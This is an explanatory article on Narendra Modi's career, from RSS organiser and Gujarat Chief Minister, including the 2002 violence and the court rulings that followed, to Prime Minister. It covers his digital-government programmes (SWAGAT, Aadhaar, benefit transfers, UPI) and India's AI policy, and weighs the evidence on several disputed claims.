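# Narendra Modi: his career, digital government and India's AI policy

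## From party organiser to Chief Minister of Gujarat, up to 2014

Narendra Modi has been Prime Minister of India since May 2014, and before that he was Chief Minister of the western state of Gujarat for more than twelve years. His government decides how India regulates AI, how much public money goes into it and what the country argues for at international summits. Some of the methods he brought to that work date from his time in Gujarat, as does many critics' distrust of him.

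### The organiser

Modi's career began in the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS), a Hindu nationalist volunteer organisation founded in 1925. The RSS regards India as fundamentally a Hindu nation and runs local branches where members meet for drill and talks. It does not contest elections itself. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), founded in 1980 by veterans of an earlier party with the same roots, is formally separate, but the RSS supplies it with volunteers at election time and lends it some of its full-time organisers, known as pracharaks.

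India is a federation. A Chief Minister heads a state government, which controls the police, land, farming and most public hospitals. The Prime Minister heads the central government, which controls defence, foreign policy, the currency and telecommunications. Both need majority support in an elected chamber, so a ruling party can replace a Chief Minister between elections.

Modi became a pracharak in Gujarat after the 1971 war with Pakistan. When Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared the Emergency of 1975–77, jailed opponents and banned the RSS, Modi went underground, helped print pamphlets against her government and set up safe houses for wanted activists. In 1978 the RSS put him in charge of its work around the cities of Surat and Vadodara, and in 1985 it assigned him to the BJP.

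Two years later he planned the party's campaign for the Ahmedabad city election, which it won comfortably, and he became organising secretary of the BJP in Gujarat. An organising secretary finds and places workers, keeps local committees active, calms disputes over who gets to stand for election, and deals with the RSS, which usually supplies the person for the job. Modi made his name in this backroom role through campaigns that other people fronted. He helped organise the Ram Rath Yatra of 1990, in which the BJP's president, L. K. Advani, toured India to demand a Hindu temple on the site of a mosque at Ayodhya, and a second national procession under Murli Manohar Joshi in 1991–92. Party leaders also gave his strategy much of the credit for the BJP's victory in the 1995 Gujarat state election.

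That November he moved to Delhi as a national secretary responsible for the northern states of Haryana and Himachal Pradesh. From January 1998 (some accounts say May) until October 2001 he was General Secretary (Organisation), the party's top organisational post.

By then Keshubhai Patel, the BJP's Chief Minister in Gujarat, was ill, his government faced allegations of corruption and resentment over its response to the Bhuj earthquake of January 2001, and the party was losing by-elections. The national leadership wanted a new Chief Minister. Advani worried that Modi had never governed anything. Modi turned down an offer to serve as Patel's deputy, saying that he would be "fully responsible for Gujarat or not at all". He took the oath as Chief Minister on 7 October 2001, having never held elected office. The constitution gives a minister without a seat in the legislature six months to win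 one, and Modi did so in a by-election on 24 February 2002.

### The violence of 2002

Three days later a fire on a train at Godhra, in eastern Gujarat, killed 59 people, many of them Hindu volunteers returning from Ayodhya. Modi publicly blamed local Muslims, and a trial court later convicted 34 people of the attack. The Vishwa Hindu Parishad, a Hindu nationalist group close to the RSS, called a general strike, and mobs began to attack Muslims across the state. *Zakia Ahsan Jafri versus State of Gujarat* (2022), a Supreme Court of India judgment, recounts how they killed 69 people at Gulberg Society, a housing complex in Ahmedabad. One of the dead was Ehsan Jafri, a former member of Parliament.

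The official toll was 790 Muslims and 254 Hindus killed, including those shot by police, with another 223 people missing and 2,548 injured, according to a written answer to the upper house of Parliament, the Rajya Sabha's *Persons Killed in Gujarat Riots* (2005). Human Rights Watch's *We Have No Orders To Save You* (2002) reports unofficial estimates as high as 2,000 dead. Its *Compounding Injustice* cites an official estimate that the violence reached 151 towns and 993 villages.

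India's National Human Rights Commission found a "comprehensive failure" by the state government to protect its people. Human Rights Watch alleged in its 2002 report that the state had taken part in the attacks, and its *India* (2005) referred to Modi's own role in "orchestrating" them. Modi's government had, however, imposed curfews in 26 cities, issued shoot-at-sight orders and called for the army, though the violence still spread.

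On 18 March 2005 the US State Department refused Modi a diplomatic visa, on the technical ground that his trip did not qualify for one, and revoked his tourist and business visa under a law barring foreign officials responsible for severe violations of religious freedom. In a statement published by Outlook, the American ambassador said the decision was based on Modi's position as head of the state government from February to May 2002, which made him responsible for how its institutions performed. The ambassador did not accuse him of directing the mobs. The United States lifted the bar once he became Prime Minister.

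The question of Modi's personal guilt took two decades to pass through India's courts. In March 2008 the Supreme Court set up a Special Investigation Team, under a former head of the Central Bureau of Investigation, to look again at the gravest cases. In April 2009 the court told the team to examine a complaint by Zakia Jafri, Ehsan Jafri's widow, who had accused 63 people, including Modi, of conspiracy.

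An important allegation against Modi concerned a meeting at his house on the night of the train fire. Sanjiv Bhatt, a police intelligence officer, claimed that he was there and heard Modi tell officials that Hindus should be allowed to vent their anger. The investigators did not believe Bhatt. Seven senior officials told them that he had not attended. Bhatt claimed to have arrived in the police chief's car, but the logbook listed only the chief and a bodyguard. A subordinate whom Bhatt named as a witness denied the story and complained to the police of being pressured to sign a false affidavit. However, a driver, since dismissed from the force, supported part of Bhatt's account.

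The team's February 2012 final report recommended closing the case. Raju Ramachandran, a senior advocate whom the Supreme Court had appointed as amicus curiae (an independent adviser to the judges), agreed with most of the report but not with the part about the meeting. He thought the alleged remarks were enough, at a preliminary stage, to make out several offences against Modi, including promoting enmity between religious groups. In practice, he and the team disagreed about whether investigators could discard a doubtful witness's testimony or should leave it for a trial court to test.

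A magistrate sided with the investigators in December 2013, and the Gujarat High Court did the same in 2017. On 24 June 2022 the Supreme Court of India dismissed Jafri's appeal. The three judges found nothing that raised even a suspicion of a conspiracy at the highest level. They praised the investigators and wrote that people who had kept the case going for an "ulterior design" should face proceedings.

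Jafri's lawyers had spent 14 days of hearings on evidence that they argued the investigators had ignored. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Zakia Jafri*, this included undercover recordings by the magazine Tehelka, records of phone calls to and from police stations, and the transfer of officers who had protested. The judges found the material unreliable, uncorroborated or irrelevant. They rejected the phone records partly because the police had not kept copies, even though the police were among those under suspicion.

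The ruling also leaves more open than Modi's supporters tend to acknowledge. The judges treated a breakdown of administration as different from a conspiracy, and held that the investigators' brief covered only conspiracy. They cited the quick arrival of army reinforcements as evidence of prompt action, but also described the violence as "bordering on failure of the State machinery". India's highest court therefore found clearly in Modi's favour on conspiracy, but the Human Rights Commission's verdict still stands on whether his government did enough to protect Muslims. By 2022, trial courts had convicted 176 people across the nine cases that the team investigated, including the 34 in the train case, though higher courts overturned some of those verdicts.

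Modi nevertheless kept his position. He offered to resign in April 2002, but the party refused. He then brought the state election forward to December, campaigned with a good deal of anti-Muslim rhetoric, and won 127 of the 182 seats. He won again in 2007 and 2012.

### Did Gujarat grow faster under Modi?

After 2002 Modi talked less about religion and more about investment. He set up technology parks and courted companies at a regular summit called Vibrant Gujarat. By the time he ran for Prime Minister, his supporters were promoting the "Gujarat model" for the whole country.

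Gujarat grew fast under Modi, but it was already one of India's richest states and already growing fast when he arrived, which makes it hard to credit him. In *Did Gujarat's Growth Rate Accelerate under Modi?*, Ghatak and Roy (2014) addressed this with a standard method called difference-in-differences. They calculated the gap between Gujarat's growth rate and India's for the 1990s and for 2000–2011, then subtracted the first gap from the second. If Modi had changed the state's course, its lead over the rest of the country should have widened. They measured growth in two ways, by averaging the yearly rates and by fitting a trend line through each period.

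| Growth in income per head, % a year | 1980s | 1990s | 2000–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat (average of yearly rates) | 4.4 | 4.8 | 6.9 |
| India (average of yearly rates) | 3.2 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| Gujarat's lead | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Gujarat (fitted trend) | 2.6 | 5.6 | 8.0 |
| India (fitted trend) | 2.7 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Gujarat's lead | −0.1 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

Gujarat's lead over the national growth rate widened by 0.3 percentage points on one measure and 0.2 on the other, which Ghatak and Roy treat as no real change. Starting the count in 2001, to leave out the year of the earthquake, reduces the trend figure to 0.1. In their year-by-year comparison, Gujarat began to pull ahead just after 1992, when India was opening up its economy, and the gap is statistically significant from 1994, when Modi was still a party organiser. Other states also grew fast afterwards. Maharashtra's lead over the country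 grew from 0.8 to 1.2 points, Haryana went from a point below the national rate to 1.3 above it, and Bihar, one of the poorest states, went from 1.0% a year to 7.1%.

Modi may still have made a difference. The method assumes that Gujarat's lead would have stayed the same without him, but the economist Bibek Debroy had argued that richer states find it harder to sustain a high growth rate. If he was right, keeping the lead was itself an achievement. However, Maharashtra and Haryana are also rich, and they did at least as well.

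A few months earlier, Arvind Panagariya, an economist at Columbia University, had made the case for Modi in an October 2013 newspaper column, *Narendra Modi's real report card*. He disputed the claim that Gujarat had always grown faster than India, citing a study that put the state's trend growth below the national average in the 1960s and 1980s. Ghatak and Roy replied that the result for the 1980s depends on how growth is measured. Even if Panagariya is right about that decade, Gujarat's growth accelerated in the 1990s, under other Chief Ministers.

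Panagariya has a stronger case on some of the social figures. Between 2004–05 and 2011–12, poverty in Gujarat fell by 15.2 percentage points, compared with 15.3 nationally. Panagariya considers this a good result for a state that started with less poverty, but it is hardly a sign of exceptional government. Poverty among rural Muslims fell much more, by 23.3 points. The number of girls per thousand boys rose from 865 to 903 within a few years, while the national figure rose from 892 to 905. Panagariya's most striking figure, a 32-point drop in the share of underweight children, comes from the records of a public nutrition programme, which are weaker evidence than a household survey.

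Gujarat did less well in schooling. Its rank among 28 states for the share of young pupils who could subtract slipped from 22nd in 2006 to 23rd in 2012, according to Swaminomics' *Gujarat is India's top state in economic freedom*. The column is favourable to Modi and argues that voters should judge him on the quality of governance, which statisticians rarely measure.

The evidence in Modi's favour is stronger in particular sectors. Farm output in Gujarat grew faster than the national trend during his tenure, as The Wire noted in an otherwise sceptical account of the Gujarat model. Outlook's critical essay *Hear That Hollow in the Drumbeat* called his electricity reform exemplary, but noted that much of the state's recent industrial growth was in oil refining, which employs few people. So he seems to have sustained Gujarat's already fast growth and run parts of the state well.

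The best-known deal Modi gave an investor involved the factory that Tata Motors built for its cheap car, the Nano. According to a biography of Modi that the Carnegie Endowment (2013) relayed with some caution, the state sold Tata 1,100 acres at less than a tenth of the market price. It also lent the company Rs 9,570 crore (a crore is ten million), more than three times what Tata was investing, at 0.1% interest. If those figures are right, the public paid heavily for the prestige of the project.

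### Computers in government, holograms on stage

In April 2003, a year and a half after becoming Chief Minister, Modi started an online system for complaints against state officials. It is called SWAGAT, short for State Wide Attention on Grievances by Application of Technology, which also means "welcome". The system is still running, and a later Chief Minister, Bhupendra Patel, resolved more than 27,600 complaints through it in three and a half years, according to The Week's *Under Gujarat govt's SWAGAT initiative CM Patel resolved over 27 600 complaints* (2025).

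The main hearing takes place on the fourth Thursday of each month. According to the Gujarat Chief Minister's Office, people bring their complaints to the office in the morning. Staff check and register each one, then send it over the network to the responsible state, district or sub-district authority, which must enter a reply by the afternoon. The Chief Minister then hears the complainants, with officials from their districts in the session, and gives instructions on the spot. Applicants learn the decision and can follow the proceedings online.

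SWAGAT's software is simple. The system's force comes from the few hours in the middle of the day when an official who has delayed a case for months must explain why, in writing, to the most powerful person in the state. One Chief Minister can hear only so many cases, so district heads held their own hearings from the first day. Sub-districts followed in January 2008 and villages in February 2011, according to narendramodi.in's *Gujarat's award winning SWAGAT initiative completes 10 years*.

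How well SWAGAT works is hard to tell, because the official success rates disagree. While Modi was still Chief Minister, narendramodi.in's *A session of SWAGAT online grievance redressal programme held in Gandhinagar* reported nearly 250,000 complaints, about 91% of them settled. The Prime Minister's Office later put the rate at more than 99%. DeshGujarat's *Over 94% of public grievances successfully resolved under SWAGAT program* (2023) reported that 568,643 of 600,642 complaints, or 94.67%, had been resolved. That leaves about 32,000 open, where a 99% rate would leave about 6,000. None of these counts shows whether complainants considered the matter settled. Finding that out would take a survey. Awards are a poor substitute for an evaluation, but SWAGAT won a United Nations public service award in 2010 and a national one in 2013, the second while the rival Congress party led the central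 government, as MyGov's *SWAGAT is an earliest model in e-governance, transparency and e-accountability* points out.

Village-level hearings required internet connections in the villages. Under a programme called e-Gram, the state put computers and an internet link into village council offices, where residents could also apply for certificates and other documents without travelling to town.

Modi also used technology to win votes. In the 2012 state campaign he addressed crowds in several places at once through life-size projections that looked three-dimensional. The press called them holograms, but they relied on an old theatrical technique. A camera filmed him in a studio, and a projector at each rally threw the picture onto a thin transparent screen that the audience could not see. The technique suited a party that was building its whole campaign around one man. Modi used the holograms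 nationwide in the 2014 general election, which gave the BJP a majority in Parliament and made him Prime Minister.

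## Prime Minister and Digital India, from 2014

### Three elections

In the 2014 election, the BJP won 282 of the 543 seats in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament. No party had won a majority there on its own since 1984. Modi led the BJP to a bigger win in 2019, but the party lost its majority in 2024, although its share of the vote barely fell.

| Election | BJP share of the vote | BJP seats | Seats of the BJP and its allies |
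|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 31.0% | 282 | 336 |
| 2019 | 37.4% | 303 | 353 |
| 2024 | 36.6% | 240 | 293 (292 in some counts) |

A majority requires 272 seats, so since 2024 Modi has needed his partners in the National Democratic Alliance. The most important were two regional parties, the Telugu Desam Party of Andhra Pradesh, with 16 seats, and the Janata Dal (United) of Bihar, with 12. He would lose his majority only if both withdrew. Both states benefited from the first budget after the election. In August 2024 the government also withdrew an advertisement for 45 senior civil service posts after allies complained that it reserved none for disadvantaged castes. However, the BJP kept the main ministries, and the partners stayed in the alliance. IANS's *NDA defies doom predictions, stays united as Modi 3.0 turns two* (2026), a report friendly to the government, described a cohesive alliance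 and a crumbling opposition.

The two parties then lost much of their leverage without an election. In June 2026, 20 MPs broke away from the Trinamool Congress, an opposition party, and offered Modi their support. This took the alliance to about 313 seats, according to IANS's *As NDA consolidates itself in Parliament, Opposition alliance keeps falling apart* (2026). With that many seats, Modi could lose both regional parties and still have a majority. Sharma (2026), in *How the Tenth Schedule is reshaping India's coalition politics*, also attributed their reduced weight to defections in other parties. The government can still lose votes. Thakur (2026) recounted in *Inside peek* that it was defeated in April 2026 over bills linked to reserved seats for women and did not win in the Lok Sabha until 1 December.

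### The Prime Minister's Office

Within days of taking office in 2014, Modi abolished the groups of ministers that had settled disputes between ministries. Departments now had to take problems to the Cabinet Secretariat or the Prime Minister's Office. The official list of portfolios put "all important policy issues" under the Prime Minister, which was unprecedented according to a book excerpt in The Wire. The book has links to Mallikarjun Kharge, president of the opposition Congress party, but a separate book extract, Governance Now's *How Prime Minister's Office functions*, gives a similar account. In that extract, the office sets each ministry's agenda and ministers carry it out, except for Amit Shah, the home minister, who has a real part in the main decisions.

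Several of the officials closest to Modi served in Gujarat. One of them, P. K. Mishra, received cabinet rank in 2019 and later became his principal secretary, the top civil servant in the Prime Minister's Office, according to The Wire's *In Past Ten Years, a Gujarat-Heavy PMO*. In March 2015 Modi started PRAGATI, a series of video conferences in which he questions senior officials about delayed projects and complaints, much as he had done through SWAGAT in Gujarat.

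An October 2014 analysis from the Carnegie Endowment predicted that this concentration of power would improve the work of the bureaucracy but slow decisions that needed clearance at the top. The withdrawal of high-value banknotes in 2016 suggests another drawback. Very few people in the government knew of the plan beforehand, so very few could object. On the evening of 8 November, Modi announced on television that the 500- and 1,000-rupee notes, about 86% of the country's cash by value, would stop being legal tender at midnight. He wanted to wipe out hoards of untaxed cash, but people returned more than 99% of the notes to the banks.

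The Hindu pointed out that Indira Gandhi drew power into her own office before Modi did, and that most Chief Ministers, including several of his opponents, have done the same.

### Digital India

Modi launched Digital India on 1 July 2015. The programme had three aims: to give every citizen an internet connection and a digital identity, to put government services online, and to teach people to use them. The main components included:

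- BharatNet, a fibre-optic network meant to reach every village council.
- Common Service Centres, small shops where an operator fills in online forms for people who cannot do it themselves.
- DigiLocker, an online store for official documents such as driving licences and school certificates.
- Training in basic digital skills, and support for electronics manufacturing.

Much of this was already under way before Modi became prime minister, so he deserves credit more for expanding and persisting with it than for inventing it. The Congress-led government of Manmohan Singh had approved a national e-governance plan, which included the service centres, in 2006 and the fibre network in 2011. It had also created Aadhaar, a twelve-digit identity number tied to a person's fingerprints and iris scans, and issued the first number in 2010. In April 2014 Modi dismissed Aadhaar as a "political gimmick"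 and complained that nobody had answered his questions about its security risks. That July, weeks after taking office, he met Nandan Nilekani, the software entrepreneur who had built Aadhaar, and decided to keep it. His government then made it central to welfare.

By mid-2026 India had 102.86 crore internet connections and DigiLocker had more than 70 crore users, according to ministry figures carried by the Cincinnati Sun. Many people have two connections, so the first figure is not a count of people online. The price of a gigabyte of mobile data had fallen from about Rs 270 in 2014 to between Rs 8 and Rs 10. The steepest fall followed the arrival of Reliance Jio, a private company that gave data away for its first months in 2016, though the ministry lists the lower price among the programme's achievements. Webindia123's *As Digital India turns 11, govt bets on AI, semiconductors* (2026)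 reported that the programme has since turned towards chips and, through the IndiaAI Mission, AI.

### How a subsidy reaches a bank account

Under direct benefit transfer, the government pays money into people's bank accounts instead of selling them cheap goods or sending cash through local officials. It began under Singh in January 2013, and Modi greatly expanded it.

Cooking gas was the first very large case. Each household used to be able to buy 12 cylinders a year at a low fixed price, and the government paid the oil companies the difference, as The Wire explained in a check of Modi's savings claims. A dealer could therefore profit by inventing a household and selling its cheap cylinders to a restaurant. Under the new scheme, called PAHAL, every cylinder costs the market price and the subsidy follows separately:

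1. A household gives its Aadhaar number to its gas dealer and its bank. The account may be one of the basic ones that banks opened under Jan Dhan, a campaign that Modi started in August 2014.
2. The household orders a cylinder and pays the dealer the full price.
3. The oil company records the delivery and sends out a payment instruction with the Aadhaar number and the amount, on average about Rs 370 a cylinder in 2014–15.
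4. A central directory shows which bank most recently linked an account to that number, and the money goes there.
5. The bank credits the account and sends a text message to the household's phone.

Households without Aadhaar could give their bank details instead. PM-KISAN, a scheme that pays farmers every four months, uses a similar chain.

The fourth step is a weak point, because a new link silently replaces the old one. In 2017 the phone company Airtel turned out to have opened accounts at its own payments bank for millions of customers who had only meant to verify their phone numbers. Their gas subsidies went into accounts that many of them did not know they had. The Aadhaar authority temporarily barred the company from using its system.

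### UPI

The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) moves money between bank accounts by phone within seconds. A customer scans a shop's code, types in an amount and confirms it with a PIN. The app passes the request to a central switch, which signals the customer's bank to take the money out and the shop's bank to put it in. The two sides can use different banks and apps, which is UPI's main advantage over a private digital wallet. The National Payments Corporation of India runs the switch and launched UPI in April 2016. It is a non-profit company founded in 2008, owned by banks and regulated by the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank.

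The sudden shortage of cash in November 2016 gave people a reason to try UPI. In January 2020 the government abolished the fee banks charged shops for UPI payments, and it has since paid the banks subsidies to cover part of the lost revenue.

In November 2026 UPI carried 24.72 billion payments, 21% more than a year earlier, with a total value of Rs 31.13 lakh crore (a lakh crore is a trillion rupees), according to corporation data in IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026). Most UPI payments are small. In the first half of 2026 UPI accounted for 86.7% of India's payments by number but only 9.6% by value, and the average UPI payment was Rs 1,297, according to Reserve Bank figures in IANS's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026). UPI is the clearest success of Modi's digital policy, and he offers it to other countries as part of an Indian model.

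### How much money did the transfers save?

The government's savings figures are much harder to accept. At a rally in January 2019, Modi put the savings at more than Rs 90,000 crore. The Ministry of Finance's *Payment to Beneficiaries Through DBT* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, estimated that direct transfers "and other governance reforms" had saved Rs 4.31 lakh crore up to March 2024. The Pioneer's *Digital India plugged welfare leakages* (2026) reported that by October 2026 Modi was citing nearly Rs 5 lakh crore kept from the "wrong hands", out of about Rs 50 lakh crore paid.

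Cooking gas made up nearly half of the 2019 total, and it was the only large scheme for which the government had published its method, according to The Wire. Officials had blocked 3.34 crore connections as duplicate, fake or inactive. They multiplied that number by 12 cylinders a year and the average subsidy to get about Rs 14,800 crore for 2014–15.

The weakest part of the ministry's estimate is the figure of 12 cylinders a year. The Comptroller and Auditor General, India's state auditor, noted in *Union Commercial Compliance Report 25* (2016) that households bought an average of 6.27. Using that average in the ministry's formula cut the estimated savings for 2015–16 from Rs 9,211 crore to Rs 4,813 crore. Even the lower figure is probably too high, since an inactive connection was not costing the government anything.

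A later chapter of the CAG's report attributed most of the fall in the subsidy bill to cheaper crude oil. The bill was Rs 23,316 crore lower between April and December 2015 than in the same months of 2014. Cheaper crude accounted for Rs 21,552 crore of the fall, and a drop in the number of subsidised cylinders for only Rs 1,764 crore. The International Institute for Sustainable Development, a Canadian think tank, estimated a net loss of Rs 97 crore for 2014–15 after counting the cost of the advances that households received on joining, according to FactChecker's *Govt's LPG Savings Not Rs 14,672 Crore But Rs 97-Crore Loss*. PAHAL covered the whole country for only the last three months of that year.

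The petroleum ministry replied to the auditor that the blocked customers would have gone on buying subsidised gas whatever happened to oil prices, so the bill would have been much higher without the scheme. Scroll's *Centre defends LPG calculations refuted by CAG report* and the Eastern Mirror both carried the statement. The ministry has a point, because a saving is measured against what would have happened otherwise, not against the previous year's bill. But the reply does not justify assuming that every blocked connection would have used its full quota. The ministry itself lowered its figure for 2015–16 to Rs 6,443 crore.

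Ministers have also cited a World Bank estimate that Aadhaar could save India $11 billion a year. In The Wire's article *The Curious Case of the World Bank and Aadhaar Savings*, the Bank said it had extrapolated the figure from two papers, one on gas and one on a rural jobs programme. The jobs paper studied smartcards in Andhra Pradesh, a separate system from Aadhaar.

The government counts deleted ration cards and rural job cards as savings, even if the family removed was entitled to help. Fake and duplicate cards made up less than 13% of the job cards deleted in 2016–17, according to official replies obtained by the economist Jean Drèze.

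### The Jharkhand experiment

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, measured how often this happens. They worked with the government of Jharkhand, a poor eastern state, as it introduced fingerprint checks in the shops that distribute subsidised grain. The researchers randomised the order in which 132 sub-districts received the machines, so they could compare places that had the checks with similar places still waiting for them.

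The checks alone did not reduce theft, because shopkeepers received as much grain as before and could steal just as much. The checks also caused more wasted trips to the shop, and the researchers estimated a 2.4% rise in exclusion, mostly among households that had not linked their ration card to Aadhaar.

In July 2017 Jharkhand took a second step, called reconciliation. It used the fingerprint records to work out how much grain each shop should still have in stock, and cut deliveries by that amount. Deliveries fell sharply. In the first month about 66% of the reduction came out of theft and 34% out of what families received. Over four months, 51% came out of theft and 49% out of what families received. Between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate recipients lost access at some point during the two reforms. Jharkhand stopped reconciliation after those four months because it was so unpopular.

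Drèze, Reetika Khera and Anmol Somanchi accepted the first result, which matched their own fieldwork, but not the claim that reconciliation had reduced theft. The state had introduced it everywhere at once, so there was no randomised comparison, and enforcement had become lax well before the end. Muralidharan and co-authors, in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, conceded that they should have made the difference in method clearer. Their evidence is still good, because the drop came abruptly and affected only the goods that the state reconciled, not sugar, salt or kerosene. Dealers who had used the machines longest also expected the going bribe for a shop licence to be 72% lower, which suggests that they thought there would be less to steal. The effect that a permanent version would have had is more speculative.

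The two sides agree that families were harmed, and the researchers blame the way Jharkhand carried out the change. The state billed shops for up to 11 months of missing grain at once, and many shopkeepers passed the shortage on to customers. The researchers estimate that starting afresh, without billing shops for past shortages, would have reduced theft without harming the average family. Recipients gained under Andhra Pradesh's smartcard scheme, which let officials override a failed fingerprint check. The central government's defence is that nobody should go hungry for lack of Aadhaar. The law allows other proof of identity, and in October 2017 the food ministry told states not to refuse rations for that reason. But the researchers found that these exceptions did not exist in practice in Jharkhand.

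### Privacy

Critics also objected that Aadhaar's single number could let officials or companies connect records from a person's whole life. The government's lawyers first argued that the constitution contained no fundamental right to privacy, and that even if it did, a poor person's right to food would outweigh it. On 24 August 2017, nine Supreme Court judges ruled unanimously that privacy is a fundamental right under the constitution. They held that the state may intrude on it only under a law, for a legitimate purpose and in proportion to that purpose.

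A five-judge bench applied that test to Aadhaar in September 2018 and, by four votes to one, largely sided with the government. The majority accepted that the system collected little data and helped poor people claim what they were owed. The state could therefore require Aadhaar for welfare and income tax, but not for bank accounts or phone numbers, and private companies could not demand it. Justice D. Y. Chandrachud dissented and would have struck down the whole law because the government had passed it as a "money bill". The upper house, where Modi lacked a majority when the law was passed, cannot block such bills. In 2019 Parliament let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar again with the customer's consent.

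India had no general data protection law until August 2023, when it enacted the Digital Personal Data Protection Act. The Act requires companies to obtain consent for most uses of personal data and to report leaks, with fines of up to Rs 250 crore. But the central government can exempt any state body on grounds such as security or public order, and it also appoints the board that enforces the law. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister responsible, argued that a state cannot stop to seek consent during an earthquake or a criminal investigation, and that European law has more exemptions than India's. The comparison is weak because European exemptions must be necessary and proportionate, while the Indian Act sets no such test for the government's power to exempt its own agencies.

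The Act also narrowed citizens' right to information about officials by removing a public-interest test from the clause that protects personal details. The government replies that another clause still allows disclosure in the public interest. The change took effect as soon as the government issued the rules in November 2025, while companies got 18 months to meet most of their new duties.

### Internet shutdowns

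Internet shutdowns are frequent in India, even though Modi's government has put payments and public services online. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 116 shutdowns in 2023 and 84 in 2024. India had the most of any country every year from 2018 to 2023, and in 2024 it was second to Myanmar, which had 85. The longest began in Kashmir in August 2019, when Modi's government revoked the region's autonomy. Fast mobile internet did not return until February 2021.

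S. Jaishankar, the foreign minister, defended the Kashmir shutdown by asking how the government could cut off militants from their handlers while leaving everyone else connected. Governments elsewhere in India have used shutdowns to stop rumours during riots and to prevent cheating in exams. State governments, including some run by Modi's opponents, order most shutdowns, so he is not responsible for all of them. In January 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that authorities must publish their orders and cannot suspend the internet indefinitely, but it did not itself restore Kashmir's connection.

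It is unclear whether internet shutdowns prevent violence. In 2021 a parliamentary committee found that the central government kept no national record of shutdowns and had never studied whether they worked.

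## AI in India's domestic policy, 2018–2026

### AI for All

Modi's government first set out a plan for AI in June 2018, when NITI Aayog published its *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*. NITI Aayog is a government think tank that Modi created in 2015 to replace the Planning Commission, and he chairs it. His finance minister, Arun Jaitley, had asked it for a national AI programme in his 2018 budget speech.

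The strategy's slogan was "AI for All". NITI Aayog picked five fields where it thought AI could do the most social good: healthcare, farming, education, cities and transport. It also argued that tools built for Indian clinics or farms would suit much of the developing world. It listed a shortage of researchers, expensive computing and poor access to data as the main obstacles, and proposed research centres, a shared computing platform and a data marketplace. Large-scale funding took almost six years to arrive. Modi was still using the slogan in 2026.

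### The IndiaAI Mission

On 7 March 2024 the cabinet, which Modi chairs, approved the IndiaAI Mission, with Rs 10,371.92 crore to spend over five years. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, under Ashwini Vaishnaw, runs it. Modi sets broad aims and announces targets, while the ministry writes the rules, runs the tenders and chooses the projects. Vaishnaw credits Modi with the instruction to "democratise technology", according to webindia123's *PM has given guidance to democratise technology* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily tell how far Modi shaped the details.

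The mission has seven components. The government gave Parliament this split in December 2024:

| Component | What it pays for | Rs crore | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Cheap access to AI chips | 4,563 | 44% |
| Innovation Centre | Indian AI models | 1,971 | 19% |
| Startup Financing | Investment in AI companies | 1,943 | 19% |
| FutureSkills | Fellowships and training labs | 883 | 9% |
| Application Development | AI tools for public services | 689 | 7% |
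| Datasets Platform | AIKosh, a library of data and models | 200 | 2% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Safety research and tools | 20 | 0.2% |

Administration takes the remaining 1%.

Sahdev (2026) argues in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* that computing gets too much of this funding. Chips become cheaper every year whether or not India subsidises them, and the ones in use today will soon be outdated. Sahdev considers good data in India's many languages the country's real advantage, and nobody else is likely to collect it. The argument is good, but the table makes data look more neglected than it is, because the government also pays for language data through Bhashini, a separate translation programme. A start-up that wants to train a model this year also cannot wait for chip prices to fall.

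### How a start-up gets computing time

AI developers train and run most models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. For its GPU scheme, the Indian government invites data-centre companies to bid an hourly price for each type of chip, and the lowest bid sets the rate. The government does not own most of the GPUs in the scheme. After three rounds, the average rate was about Rs 115 an hour, and the rate for Nvidia's H100 was about Rs 140, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

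A start-up then applies through an online portal, where it proves that it is eligible, describes its project, and says which chips it needs and for how many hours. If the reviewers approve the request, the mission pays up to 40% of the bill and the start-up pays the company the rest. Forty per cent off Rs 115 leaves Rs 69, close to the rate of about Rs 65 that Sahdev quotes. Researchers, students and public bodies can apply too.

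Companies building large models for the mission get bigger allocations on different terms. In 2025 the ministry gave Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up, six months' use of 4,096 H100s. In return, the state may take a 1–2% stake in the company, which a funding round valued at $1.5 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*.

### Have the chips arrived?

The mission surpassed its original target of 10,000 GPUs. In February 2026, Modi told world leaders that 38,000 were available and that India would add 24,000 more within six months, according to PMINDIA's *PM’s remarks in Leaders’ Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). That would have brought the total to 62,000 by August.

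In late June the ministry counted just over 45,000 chips, Webindia123 reported. In October it was still seeking bids for another 10,000, which would bring the total to only about 55,000. So the government seems to have missed Modi's deadline by a wide margin, though it has several times as many chips as it first promised.

Demand may be a bigger problem than supply. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official told Business Standard. By August the ministry had approved 237 projects for subsidised computing, with a combined 9.318 million hours of GPU time. If all 45,000 chips ran around the clock, they would provide that in less than nine days. The figure probably leaves out the largest users, since Sarvam's allocation alone is about 18 million hours. Even so, it suggests that many of the chips get little subsidised use.

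In response, the government plans to let the companies sell spare GPU time to customers abroad at commercial rates. In the new bidding round, it will also buy five years of GPU time in advance and allocate it as applicants come forward. Buying in advance strengthens Sahdev's objection, because the state, rather than the companies, would bear the cost if the chips sat idle or went out of date. At Rs 115 an hour, five years of continuous use of 10,000 GPUs would cost about Rs 5,000 crore, more than the mission's whole computing budget, although such a large order should earn a discount and users would pay part of the bill.

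### Models and projects

By August 2026 the government had chosen 20 proposals for Indian foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other developers can adapt. Twelve are for large models and eight for small ones, and the developers keep the intellectual property. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) lists what they had already launched:

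- Sarvam's models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and its product Indus.
- A speech-to-speech model from Gnani.AI.
- Multilingual models from BharatGen, a consortium led by universities.
- A video generator from Avataar AI.

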